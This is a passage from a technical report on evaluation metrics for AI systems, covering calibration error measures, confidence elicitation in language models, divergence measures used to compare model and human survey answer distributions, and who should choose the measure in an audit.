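Gopalan and Hu suggest judging all these scores against the "distance to calibration", the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the second forecaster it is at most 0.01, because changing every forecast to 50% would be enough. ECE is the average change under one particular correction, which replaces each stated probability with the actual rate at that probability. Here that changes 49% to 0% and 51% to 100%.

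An auditor can't always work out a model's distance from calibration from a list of predictions and outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a 37.5% chance for half of all events and 62.5% for the other half, and half the events in each group happen. If nothing else distinguishes the events, the smallest change that calibrates the model is to move every prediction to 50%, an average change of 0.125. But suppose a fifth of the events in each group are clearly different from the rest, and these always happen in the 37.5% group and never happen in the 62.5% group. The other events then happen exactly as often as the model predicts, so only the unusual fifth needs to move to 50%, an average change of 0.025 across all predictions. The list of predictions and outcomes looks the same in both cases.

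The smooth calibration error is 0.016 in both. It is within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the list. The largest compatible distance can be much greater, but Gopalan and Hu report a proof that it is at most four times the square root of the smallest. An auditor who finds a tiny smooth error can therefore be sure that some small repair exists.

### What a user can lose

Suppose someone loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet. If the forecasts are calibrated, the best rule is to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%. If they are not, a different rule based on them may work better. Calibration decision loss is the most that any user can lose by taking the predictions at face value instead of following the best rule, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated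 predictor.

Gopalan and Hu show that decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error (ECE) and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.05, the decision loss could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.10. They give two predictors close to these extremes.

The first predictor always gives 50%, but the event happens 55% of the time. A user who relies on this predictor and earns 1 point for each correct guess has no reason to prefer either guess, and may guess that the event won't happen. That user is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, and so earns an average of 0.10 points less per guess.

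The second predictor's probabilities are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is five points too high. A user who acts when the chance is at least 30% makes a mistake only when the prediction is between 30% and 35%. About one prediction in 19 falls in that range, and each mistake does little harm because the true chance is close to 30%. No user can lose more than about 0.0026 on average.

Both predictors have an ECE and a smooth error of 0.05. An auditor who set a pass mark of 0.01 on decision loss would pass the second predictor and fail the first by a wide margin. The errors are the same size, but the first predictor's errors all affect the same users.

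The two parts of log loss and the Brier score can also be understood in terms of decisions. For each decision, the loss from trusting the predictions is a divergence between two sets of pairs: predictions with their real outcomes, and predictions with outcomes drawn from them. The divergence depends on the payoffs. For example, the calibration part of the Brier score is this loss for a user whose payoff is 1 minus the squared error.

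Decision loss shares ECE's main weakness. It is about 0.48 for the forecaster who gives 49% and 51%, because a user who prepares for rain whenever the forecast chance is at least 49% prepares every day. A constant forecast of 50% has a decision loss of zero, even though the same user would still prepare every day and be no better off. The losses differ because the user could follow a much better rule with the 49% and 51% forecasts, but doesn't.

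A low smooth error gives users a weaker guarantee. If the error is ε, users who add a little random noise to the predictions before acting can keep their loss to roughly the square root of ε. Gopalan and Hu know of no measure that supports decisions, is easy to estimate, stays stable under small changes and works for more than two outcomes.

### Bins and weights in practice

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2019 as showing that calibration results can depend on how the error is defined and aggregated, work from 2021 as suggesting that standard scores favour more accurate models, and work from 2022 as showing that conclusions can change with the choice of bins.

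More recent evidence suggests that the number of bins often matters little. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) tested ways of correcting the probabilities of models that label every point in an image, using street scenes, brain scans and aerial photographs of roads. For a selection of methods, they calculated ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The values barely changed, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. All four numbers are even, so this did not test the odd-and-even problem, but it shows that the choice among the usual bin counts need not affect which method ranks best.

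How much weight each bin gets mattered far more. ECE weights a bin by the number of predictions in it. Kirscher and colleagues also used average calibration error (ACE), which gives every non-empty bin the same weight. On the brain scans, they corrected the averaged probabilities of five models with a method called ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the original probabilities with a rescaled version and a uniform distribution:

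| Brain scans | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| ACE | 0.087 | 0.166 |

The correction was a complete success when measured by ECE, but it nearly doubled the error measured by ACE. ECE can depend almost entirely on the few confidence levels that contain most of the points, and most points in a brain scan are probably easy to label. A score that accounts for distance from the tumour's boundary, where labelling is harder, also worsened slightly, from 0.041 to 0.047.

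Kirscher and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each image, with 50 bins, but calculated ACE on all the images pooled, with 15 bins, so the weights may not explain the whole difference between the two scores. Still, a doctor who uses the probabilities to judge where a tumour ends should not rely on the ECE of 0.000.

### Where the confidence comes from

Developers publish little evidence about the calibration of their language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who have to decide how to obtain a model's confidence before they can score it.

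Auditors can ask the model to state a probability, or they can read the probability it gives to the words of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two methods in 20 settings (five open models on four sets of questions). They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark (right or wrong) fixed, and read the probability of the answer's words in different contexts, including after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

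The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. It was usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the full prompt. Switching from the bare question to the full prompt changed the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of that difference after the bare question (0.304). The better-calibrated method changed in eight of the 20 settings, and sampling error is unlikely to explain any of the eight.

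After the full prompt, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better in all 20 settings, so the context did more than rescale them.

The way Kim and Kang estimated calibration error made much less difference than the context did. When they replaced ten-bin ECE with three estimates that use no fixed bins, the difference between the methods moved by at most 0.027 on average. Only one of the three estimates changed the winner, in one setting. They also tried 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 bins, and the context changed the winner in eight settings with each number of bins.

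This is reassuring about bins, but the choice of divergence could still matter. Two of the three alternatives estimate much the same average gap as ECE, and Kim and Kang did not test the calibration part of log loss or decision loss.

When Kim and Kang changed the marking rule to require an exact match with a listed answer, average accuracy fell by about 11 points on the three question sets they used for this test. The difference in ECE between word probabilities and stated probabilities changed by 0.181 when they read the probabilities after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the full prompt. After the bare question, the word probabilities were mostly below accuracy and the stated ones were above it, so lower accuracy improved the calibration of the first and worsened that of the second. After the full prompt, both were too high, so lower accuracy worsened both. The marking rule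 is part of the target, so an auditor has to settle it before comparing measures.

### Models of different accuracy

If two models state 100% confidence in every answer, each has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary comparisons unfair, because the two models express confidence in the same way.

To find out how often accuracy affects the ranking, they compared eight pairs of models or settings. Three pairs were a small and a large model from the same family, and five were the same model with more and less reasoning. They used five sets of questions, three ways of obtaining confidence, and both ECE and the Brier score. They then repeated each comparison with three controls for accuracy:

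- **Reweighting.** They gave the more accurate model's wrong answers extra weight until its accuracy matched the other model's.
- **Shared results.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Shared answers.** They had both models judge the same pool of answers, which contained one from each model.

In 265 of the 720 comparisons between an ordinary ranking and a controlled one (37%), the two models swapped order. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions to allow for sampling error, 122 of these reversals recurred in at least 95% of the samples. Many of the 265 were therefore close calls, but about one in six of all the comparisons gave a fairly secure reversal.

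Here are the ECEs of two models, based on their stated confidence on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 41.4% of the questions correctly and the larger Qwen2.5-72B answered 71.7%.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Reweighting | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared results | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Shared answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

Without a control, the larger model is clearly better calibrated than the smaller one. It is clearly worse after reweighting and about equal on questions with shared results, but better again when both models judge the same answers.

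Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than ten points. Above ten points, they did not become steadily more common as the difference grew. Reversals were also less common on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, where the ECE ranking held under all three controls in half of the cases, compared with about a fifth on TriviaQA.

These reversals came from changing which answers counted and by how much, not from the choice of divergence measure. In each comparison, Yang and colleagues used the same score before and after the control.

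The controls also don't show which model is better calibrated. Suppose Model D gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, while Model E gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting D's answers to an accuracy of 60% would raise D's ECE to 0.20 and leave E's at zero, so the first control favours E. If D also gets every question right that E does, the models are both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions, and both are right on three-quarters of these. On this subset, D's ECE is 0.05 and E's is 0.15, so the second control favours D.

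The ordinary ECE is therefore the right measure for someone deciding whether to take a model's stated confidence at face value. The controls are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether larger models recognise their own mistakes better or just make fewer of them.

Yang and colleagues' results also include cases where the choice of score changes the winner on the same data. On TriviaQA, they measured confidence by asking each question ten times and counting how often the first answer recurred. With no control for accuracy, Qwen2.5-72B has the better Brier score (0.171 against 0.179), but Qwen2.5-7B has the better ECE (0.089 against 0.117). The two scores give different winners in three of the seven pairs that Yang and colleagues list for this test.

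Even this is not clear evidence that two measures of calibration disagree, because the second part of the Brier score tends to be lower for a model that is right 72% of the time than for one that is right 41% of the time, whatever their calibration. To find out whether the choice of divergence matters here, an auditor would have to compare ECE with only the calibration part of the Brier score.

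## Opinion-alignment audits: model answers compared with survey answers

Many opinion audits since 2023 have followed OpinionQA in comparing a model's distribution of survey answers with a population's, but researchers have not settled on a measure. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave surveys to language models. Sixteen of them name a measure for comparing the model's answers with a reference, and together they use eight different measures. Five studies use accuracy, three use squared differences, two use Wasserstein distance, one uses KL divergence and one uses Jensen-Shannon divergence.

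### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models of 2023 agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models further trained on human feedback agreed with the public less than base models did. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only slightly closer to that group's. All nine models represented some groups poorly, including widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

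Santurkar and colleagues also compared alignment scores between political groups. (The score is 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, so higher is better.) Here are three OpenAI models, with a uniform guess added for comparison:

| | Very conservative | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|
| ada (base model) | 0.811 | 0.791 |
| davinci (base model) | 0.772 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.711 |
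| Uniform guess, economic questions only | 0.834 | 0.744 |

The last row follows from Grief-Albert and colleagues' results on 59 economic questions. A guess that gives every answer 25% favours no political side, but it matches very conservative people's answers much better than very liberal people's because very conservative people's answers are more evenly spread. A model can therefore match one group better than another without leaning towards that group.

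Comparing two models against the same group avoids this problem. Text-davinci-003 scores 0.111 lower than davinci for very conservative people and 0.057 lower for very liberal people, which is better evidence that the newer model moved to the left. The table also makes ada's high scores less impressive, since a model that spread its answers almost evenly might score about as well.

### Base models against a uniform guess

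Grief-Albert and colleagues had each model play 100 respondents per question, for the public as a whole and for six groups. The models replied in their own words, and another language model sorted the replies into the four survey options. Base models came closer to people's answers than their further-trained versions did in every comparison, on both total variation distance (TV) and Wasserstein distance. The study's main finding about role-playing respondents therefore holds under either measure.

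Whether the base models were any better than a guess does depend on it. The verdict changed in nine of the 21 comparisons, because they beat the uniform guess 20 times on Wasserstein distance but only 11 times on TV. The results by group are more revealing than the totals:

| | Base models that beat the guess, Wasserstein | Base models that beat the guess, TV | Guess's TV | Base models' average TV |
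|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.251 | 0.242 |
| Democrats | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.325 | 0.252 |
| Republicans | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.250 | 0.288 |
| Very liberal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.343 | 0.269 |
| Very conservative | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.235 | 0.279 |
| Protestants | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.245 | 0.241 |
| Upper-income | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.247 | 0.258 |

An auditor who used total variation (TV) could report that base models can imitate people on the left but do worse than guessing for people on the right. That contrast almost disappears with Wasserstein distance. Even with TV, it arises mostly because guessing has a much lower error for very conservative people than for very liberal people. The base models' own errors are similar for the two groups, at 0.269 for very liberal people and 0.279 for very conservative people.

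The two measures give different results for the uniform guess because its misplaced probability has to move farther. Dividing Wasserstein distance by TV gives the average number of steps it has to move, which is 2.1 for the uniform guess and 1.5 to 1.7 for models that played respondents. A base model can therefore misplace slightly more probability than the guess and still have a much smaller Wasserstein distance.

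Some of the nine changed verdicts were close. For the public as a whole, one base model had a total variation (TV) of 0.253, against 0.251 for the guess. Only about 80 of every 100 replies fitted one of the options, and with 80 answers even a perfect model would have an average TV of about 0.07 from sampling error on a question like the one about local crime. The guess has no sampling error, so the comparison slightly favours it.

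The choice of measure also changed the order of two base models. On average across the public and the six groups, Qwen3-14B Base was closer to the survey answers than Olmo-3-32B on TV (0.263 against 0.274), but Olmo was closer on Wasserstein distance (0.443 against 0.457). Both gaps are small, and the order of these two models is not important.

### The most popular answer

People who commission a survey often want to know which answer is most popular. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's simulated answers match the public's on this point, separately from the distance between the two distributions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 1,000 people at a time, using personas drawn from earlier social-science surveys, film reviews or online purchases. A question counted as a match if the personas' top answer was the public's top answer or statistically tied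 with it. They compared the results with a baseline that arranges answers in a bell curve regardless of the question's content.

These are the results for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults:

| | Survey personas | Film-review personas | Purchase personas | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top answers matched | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| TV | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
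| JSD | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

All three sets of personas picked the public's most common answer far more often than the bell curve did, but their answer distributions were further from the public's than the bell curve was, on both total variation distance (TV) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

Personas can match the public's most common answer and still have a high total variation distance (TV) because they agree with one another too much. On a question about sexual relations between adults of the same sex, 55% of the public and 99.8% of the purchase personas gave the same answer, so the TV is 0.45. A campaign could use these personas to learn which side has a majority, but it would badly underestimate the size of the minority.

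Two very different distributions can have the same top answer, so matching top answers is not a divergence measure. A match is also easier to get with fewer human respondents, because more answers then count as tied for first place.

The opposite error occurs when a model comes close to the distribution but gets the majority answer wrong. On one question about which of two statements was closer to their view, 53% of the public chose the first and 46% the second, while the survey personas chose the first 45% of the time and the second 54%. The TV is only 0.08, even though the personas reversed the majority view. The two sets of answers also fail a chi-square test of homogeneity, which checks whether they could come from the same distribution, but they would pass with a tenth as many people and personas in the same proportions.

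If the top survey answer leads the second by m, a model with a TV below m/2 must have the right top answer, because the smallest change that erases the lead moves m/2 of the probability from the first answer to the second. On the question about the two statements, the lead is about 0.07, so the threshold is about 0.035. On the crime question, the lead is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.05. None of the three models has a TV below these thresholds. Models A and C still have the right top answer, but Model B does not.

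Personas did not always come out behind on distance. On a survey about food and medicine, Wasserstein distance and TV gave different verdicts:

| Food and medicine | Survey personas | Film-review personas | Purchase personas | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top answers matched | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| TV | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Wasserstein | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

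The bell curve is about level with the personas on TV but is clearly the worst of the four on Wasserstein distance. On a third survey, about politics, the survey personas beat the bell curve on all of these measures. On a fourth, about family life, the bell curve beat all three sets of personas on TV and Wasserstein distance, and only the purchase personas matched more top answers.

### Does a better TV mean a better winner?

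Łajewska and colleagues then reproduced a simulator that Cao and colleagues had built in 2025 by training a small language model on the World Values Survey. On 7,329 test questions, training cut the average TV from 0.498 to 0.256 and raised the share of top answers matched from 0.374 to 0.540. Training therefore improved the simulator overall by both measures.

The measures agreed much less on single questions. TV improved on 82.5% of the questions, but the simulator still had the wrong top answer on 45.9% of those. Many of these may have had the wrong top answer before training too.

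The more useful comparison is with the error rate on all questions after training, which was 46.0%. A question where TV improved was therefore hardly more likely than any other to have the right top answer. TV can fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and still be far too high to guarantee that the top answer is right. Even a fairly low TV did not guarantee this, since 21.4% of all questions had a TV below 0.3 and the wrong top answer.

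The reproduction also checked the "earth mover's distance" that Cao and colleagues had reported. The name normally means Wasserstein distance, but their code treats the two lists of shares as plain data points and ignores which answer each share belongs to. A model that reversed the town's answers about crime, to (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40), would score a perfect 0, although its TV would be 0.40 and its ordinary Wasserstein distance 1.00.

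### Averages and whole distributions

Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and compared their answers with those of people in several countries. One measure was the mean squared difference between a model's scores and people's average score, with every scale converted to a range from 0 to 1. Another was KL divergence.

The study also compared two ways of generating text. With greedy decoding, a model always takes the most probable next word, so every run gives the same answer. With sampling, the model chooses each word at random according to its probabilities, so repeated runs give a spread of answers. These are the results for LLaMA 3 when it gave only a score, with Americans as the target:

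| | Mean squared difference | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.098 | 1.71 |
| Sampling | 0.073 | 2.99 |

Sampling looks better on squared difference and much worse on KL. Measures like these can disagree because a squared difference from an average takes little account of how people's answers are spread around it. On the crime question, the average answer is exactly one step from "very safe", so a model that always answered "somewhat safe" would have a squared difference of zero, although its TV would be 0.70. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that simulated respondents can match people's averages while varying too little.

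LLaMA 3's reversal was an exception. Libovický tested four models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and sampling was better on both measures in the other seven of the eight combinations.

The choice of measure had more effect on the ranking of the models. When they reasoned first and sampled their answers, the results were:

| | Mean squared difference | KL | Self-correlation distance |
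|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |

Mistral is far ahead on both squared difference and KL, but the order of the other three models is exactly reversed. (Self-correlation distance concerns the links between answers to different questions, which a later part of this section explains.)

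Even Mistral's result depends on the measure if the auditor asks whether the model is as close to Americans as another Western population is. On squared difference, the Western countries in the study differed from one another by 0.009 to 0.024, and Mistral's 0.022 is within that range. On KL, they differed by 0.07 to 0.22, and Mistral's 0.26 is above that range.

Some of this disagreement may come from sampling error, since KL needed several hundred runs to become fully stable, while squared difference needed only about 100. The earlier studies that Libovický lists typically used between one and ten runs.

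### When rankings should agree

SimBench, the benchmark that combines 20 datasets, provides the best evidence that the choice of measure often makes little difference. Hu and colleagues compared its TV scores with JSD and with rank correlation, which measures whether a model puts the answers in the same order of popularity as people do. TV had a correlation of 0.92 with JSD and −0.57 with rank correlation. The second figure is negative because a better match means a lower TV but a higher rank correlation.

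Averages for eight leading models agree even more closely:

| | TV | Rank correlation | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.673 | 0.057 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.195 | 0.648 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.209 | 0.646 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.211 | 0.623 | 0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.216 | 0.620 | 0.069 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.225 | 0.621 | 0.079 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 0.230 | 0.609 | 0.082 |
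| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.231 | 0.593 | 0.085 |

When TV is replaced with JSD, the only change in the ranking is that GPT-4.1 drops from third place to fifth, by a margin of 0.001. When TV is replaced with rank correlation, the only change is that DeepSeek-V3 and the stronger version of o4-mini swap places, also by 0.001. Across these eight averages, the correlations with TV are 0.98 for JSD and −0.93 for rank correlation. Hu and colleagues report weaker correlations of 0.92 and −0.57 but do not say what units they compared. They may have compared single questions, which would plausibly explain the difference, since averaging over thousands of questions cancels out many disagreements between the measures.

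The results in *RADIUS* support the finding about JSD. On all four surveys, TV and JSD rank the three sets of personas and the bell curve in the same order, apart from one tie.

TV and JSD should often agree, because both depend only on how much probability each answer has. They rank Models B and C differently on the crime question, but Model C's error of leaving out an answer altogether is unusual. If two models both give every answer at least sometimes, the one that misplaces more probability will usually have the higher JSD too.

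SimBench's check does not cover Wasserstein distance or KL, so it does not show that all measures agree. But Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest when Wasserstein distance will agree with TV. The six models' misplaced probability had to move an average of 1.5 to 1.7 steps when they played respondents and 1.9 to 2.2 steps when they stated percentages. These ranges do not overlap, so an auditor who compares a model that played respondents with one that stated percentages is comparing different kinds of error.

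This explains most of the 13 reversals among the study's 91 pairs. Nine of the 13 are between a model that stated percentages and one that played respondents, and in all nine the stated percentages do better on TV and worse on Wasserstein distance. Two more involve the uniform guess, and the other two are between models that answered in the same way.

An auditor can therefore expect TV and Wasserstein distance to rank models the same way when the models make similar errors, or when one misplaces much less probability than the other. The two measures are most likely to disagree when comparing systems of different types, such as a language model and a simple baseline, which is the comparison an auditor needs to judge whether a model is any good.

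### How one person's answers hang together

All the measures so far compare answers one question at a time, so they miss how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half the town's residents feel unsafe, and the same half want more police. A model could match both shares but attribute the demand for more police to the residents who feel safe. TV, KL, JSD and Wasserstein distance would all be zero on both questions, but a council that used the model to learn why people want more police would wrongly link that demand to feeling safe.

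A different divergence measure would not correct this fault, because it lies in the distributions being compared. An auditor could instead compare how often residents and the model give each combination of answers. In the town, half of residents feel unsafe and want more police, and the other half feel safe and do not want more police. The model never gives either combination, so the TV between the combined distributions is 1. If the model answered the two questions independently, it would give each of the four combinations with probability 0.25, and the TV would be 0.5.

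This works for two questions but not for a whole survey. Ten questions with four options each have more than a million possible combinations of answers, far more than an ordinary survey has respondents. Researchers therefore usually compare correlations between pairs of questions. Libovický's 143 questions form 10,153 pairs.

To calculate correlations for a model, an auditor needs something that corresponds to a person. Libovický had each model answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treated each conversation as one respondent. The self-correlation distance is the overall difference between two tables of correlations, such as a model's and people's. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people, so every model was further from people than any two of these countries were from each other.

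Mistral 7B, which came first on squared difference and KL, was third of four on self-correlation distance. The correlations between its answers were much too strong, with an overall size of 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people, so a simulated person's answer to one question predicted their other answers too well. LLaMA 3's correlations had about the right overall size (1.70), but its self-correlation distance was 1.29 because many of them were between the wrong questions.

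Other researchers have also found that simulated people are too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several such results, including one for simulated philosophers. It also cites a study in which a Gaussian copula did as well as the best language models. A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that generates artificial respondents, without using a language model, from chosen answer shares and chosen correlations between answers.

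Williams and colleagues found a reversal between two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer as a member of a group. One was a prompt that described the group. The other was further training on posts from internet forums where members of the group answer questions. The trained versions came closer to the group's distributions of answers for eight of ten groups. The prompts came closer to the pattern of correlations:

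| | Trained | Prompted | Correlations removed | Two halves of the real survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pattern, by question | 0.090 | 0.158 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
| Similarity of pattern, by topic | −0.018 | 0.240 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Typical error, by question | 0.638 | 0.679 | 0.849 | 0.006 |
| Typical error, by topic | 0.718 | 0.676 | 0.914 | 0.011 |

Higher is better in the first two rows, and lower is better in the last two. The prompts do better on three of the four rows, but the trained versions have a smaller typical error by question. So the choice of measure still matters after the auditor has decided to compare correlations. More importantly, both methods did badly, since even 0.240 is far below the 0.997 that two halves of the real survey reach.

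Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations from the average answers of ten groups, not from individuals' answers, so they tested whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another. A model could pass that test and still give each simulated person an implausible set of opinions, because the models answered every question separately.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) checks whole sets of answers another way, by training a classifier to tell real respondents from simulated ones. A classifier that sees all of a respondent's answers can use some of the links between them, so the auditor does not have to decide in advance which links matter. But it might also succeed because of small differences in how often each answer is given, so it helps that the paper also scores distributions and correlations separately.

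### Prompts, decoding and answer formats

Two audits that use different measures usually differ in other ways too, such as the prompt or the method of collecting answers. To isolate the effect of the measure, an auditor has to keep the same answers and change only the formula. The published results of two studies allow a rough comparison of these effects. The table counts how often two models swapped order when one choice changed and the others stayed the same:

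| | What changed | Pairs of models that swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | TV to Wasserstein distance | 2 of 30 |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Playing respondents to stating percentages | 22 of 30 |
| Libovický | Squared difference to KL | 9 of 24 |
| Libovický | Score only to reasoning first | 9 of 24 |
| Libovický | Greedy decoding to sampling | 17 of 24 |

In both studies, the method of collecting answers mattered more than the choice of measure. The counts are small, and some of the swaps are trivial, such as one that depends on a squared difference of 0.073 against 0.074. The counts exclude Claude Opus 4.6, which only stated percentages. All the other models had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger models may behave differently.

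The size of the scores supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-14B had a total variation distance (TV) of 0.458 when it played respondents and 0.213 when it stated percentages. Hu and colleagues compared stated percentages with the probabilities that models give to each answer letter. Stated percentages scored better for every model they tested that had been further trained as an assistant. Many of these models scored far worse than a uniform guess when judged by their letter probabilities.

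The mix of questions also affects the verdict. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that the training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed but lowered them where people's answers were most evenly spread. A benchmark with more divisive questions would therefore favour base models, whatever the measure. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, features of the questions accounted for 61% of the variation in average JSD across 68 survey items.

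The format of the answers can reverse a ranking too. Merzlyakova and colleagues asked three models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. When the models chose from a list of answers, Mistral7B came closest to people and Gemma12B was furthest away. The ranking reversed when the models instead rated how far they agreed with each answer.

Part of that reversal comes from the arithmetic. People in the original survey had to choose one answer, but a model that rates each answer separately can agree with several. Merzlyakova and colleagues averaged the ratings for each answer and rescaled the averages to sum to 1. A model that gave every answer a middling rating would produce a uniform distribution, which is often fairly close to people's answers. Merzlyakova and colleagues accept that the lower distances in this format do not simply mean that the models understood people's opinions better.

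The effect of a set-up can also depend on the measure used. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of setting up simulated respondents and found that the same set-up could reproduce one feature of the human data very well and fail entirely on another. In Libovický's results for Mistral 7B, for example, asking the model to reason before answering cut its squared difference from 0.041 to 0.022 and its KL from 0.77 to 0.26, but raised its self-correlation distance from 1.17 to 1.62. An auditor who chose the prompt with the lowest KL would get answer shares closer to those of real people, but the correlations among the simulated people's opinions would be less realistic.

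## Who should choose the measure

The choice of measure could fall to the company that built the system, the auditor, a regulator, the people the system affects or the people who use its results. The case against leaving it to the company, or to statisticians alone, has four steps:

1. Two measures can give different verdicts on the same data.
2. The data do not show which differences between distributions matter.
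3. Choosing a measure therefore involves a judgement about values.
4. Neither the audited company nor a technician acting alone should make that judgement for everyone else.

### Data, purposes and values

Measures often agree. On SimBench, replacing total variation distance with Jensen-Shannon divergence barely changed the ranking of the leading models. If every proposed measure gives the same verdict, it hardly matters who chooses among them, and an auditor can check this by computing them all.

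Data can also rule out some measures. KL divergence works badly with 30 sampled answers per question, and every system would fail under TV on raw continuous scores. A statistician is the right person to judge these technical problems, but they usually leave several measures to choose from. Nothing in the town's survey shows whether Model A's surplus of "not at all safe" answers is worse than Model C's lack of them.

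Evidence about consequences can narrow the choice further. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss a bank that could compare two groups by their overall loan approval rates or by their approval rates among people who can't repay. In simulations by Liu and colleagues (2018), equalising the first rate sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group, because the bank lent to people who then defaulted, which left them worse off than a refusal would have. Equalising the second rate avoided this harm.

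That is a good reason to prefer the second comparison only for someone who thinks the finances of the worst-off group matter most, a view Buijsman and Veluwenkamp draw from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who thinks equal access to credit matters in itself could accept the results of every simulation and still compare approval rates. The bank is choosing between targets, but choosing a divergence measure involves the same kind of judgment, because even when we know what each error leads to, somebody has to decide how bad that is.

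The purpose of an audit sometimes settles which measure to use. An employer's fixed cut-off determines where to compare selection rates, and the council's need scores supply a ground distance. An auditor who asks about the purpose first will avoid many arguments about formulas.

But somebody chose the purpose, and a police department looking for the residents who feel least safe would want a different measure from the council's for the same survey. A broad purpose can also fit more than one measure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take an example from Baumann and Loi (2023), who start from the idea that insurance exists to spread costs over a group. On one interpretation, everyone in the group should share the risks equally, so any difference in premiums counts against the insurer. Health insurance often works like this. On another, only people with similar risks should share the costs, so a car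 insurer may charge young drivers more.

The objection therefore moves the value judgement from the formula to the statement of purpose. This is an improvement because far more people are able to dispute a stated purpose than a formula.

The last step of the argument needs more support than the others, because doctors and engineers make value judgements every day and few people think those judgements should be put to a vote. In an audit, however, the company gains from a favourable verdict, and the technician has no authority from the people who will live with the result. These are two separate reasons for someone else to control or check the choice. They don't justify excluding experts from it, since a committee with no statistician could easily pick a measure that the available sample can't support.

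### Developers

A developer knows the system better than anyone else. A vendor whose clients all interview the top 5% of applicants can tell an auditor that the median is the wrong place to look, and it may also know which rare outputs to test for.

A developer can usually find a respectable measure that favours its product. Suppose three companies sell Models A, B and C. Model A's developer could truthfully report the lowest TV, and Model C's the lowest Wasserstein distance with equal steps. Model B's developer could truthfully report the lowest Wasserstein distance with a much longer last step, on the reasonable ground that "not at all safe" is a far more serious answer.

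Meding and Hagendorff (2024) use the term "fairness hacking" for trying several fairness metrics and reporting the best result. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp see the same problem in greenwashing, where a company publishes only the environmental figures that make it look good.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed in *One Model Many Scores* that a company can change the verdict without changing the metric. They trained 61,440 models to predict which Americans on low incomes had public health insurance, then scored each model for fairness between racial groups using the equalized odds difference. This metric compares groups on two rates, the share of people with public insurance whom the model correctly identifies and the share of people without it whom the model wrongly labels as having it. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

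They kept this metric fixed and varied three other choices:

- They compared white people with everyone else combined, or compared all racial groups separately and took the largest gap.
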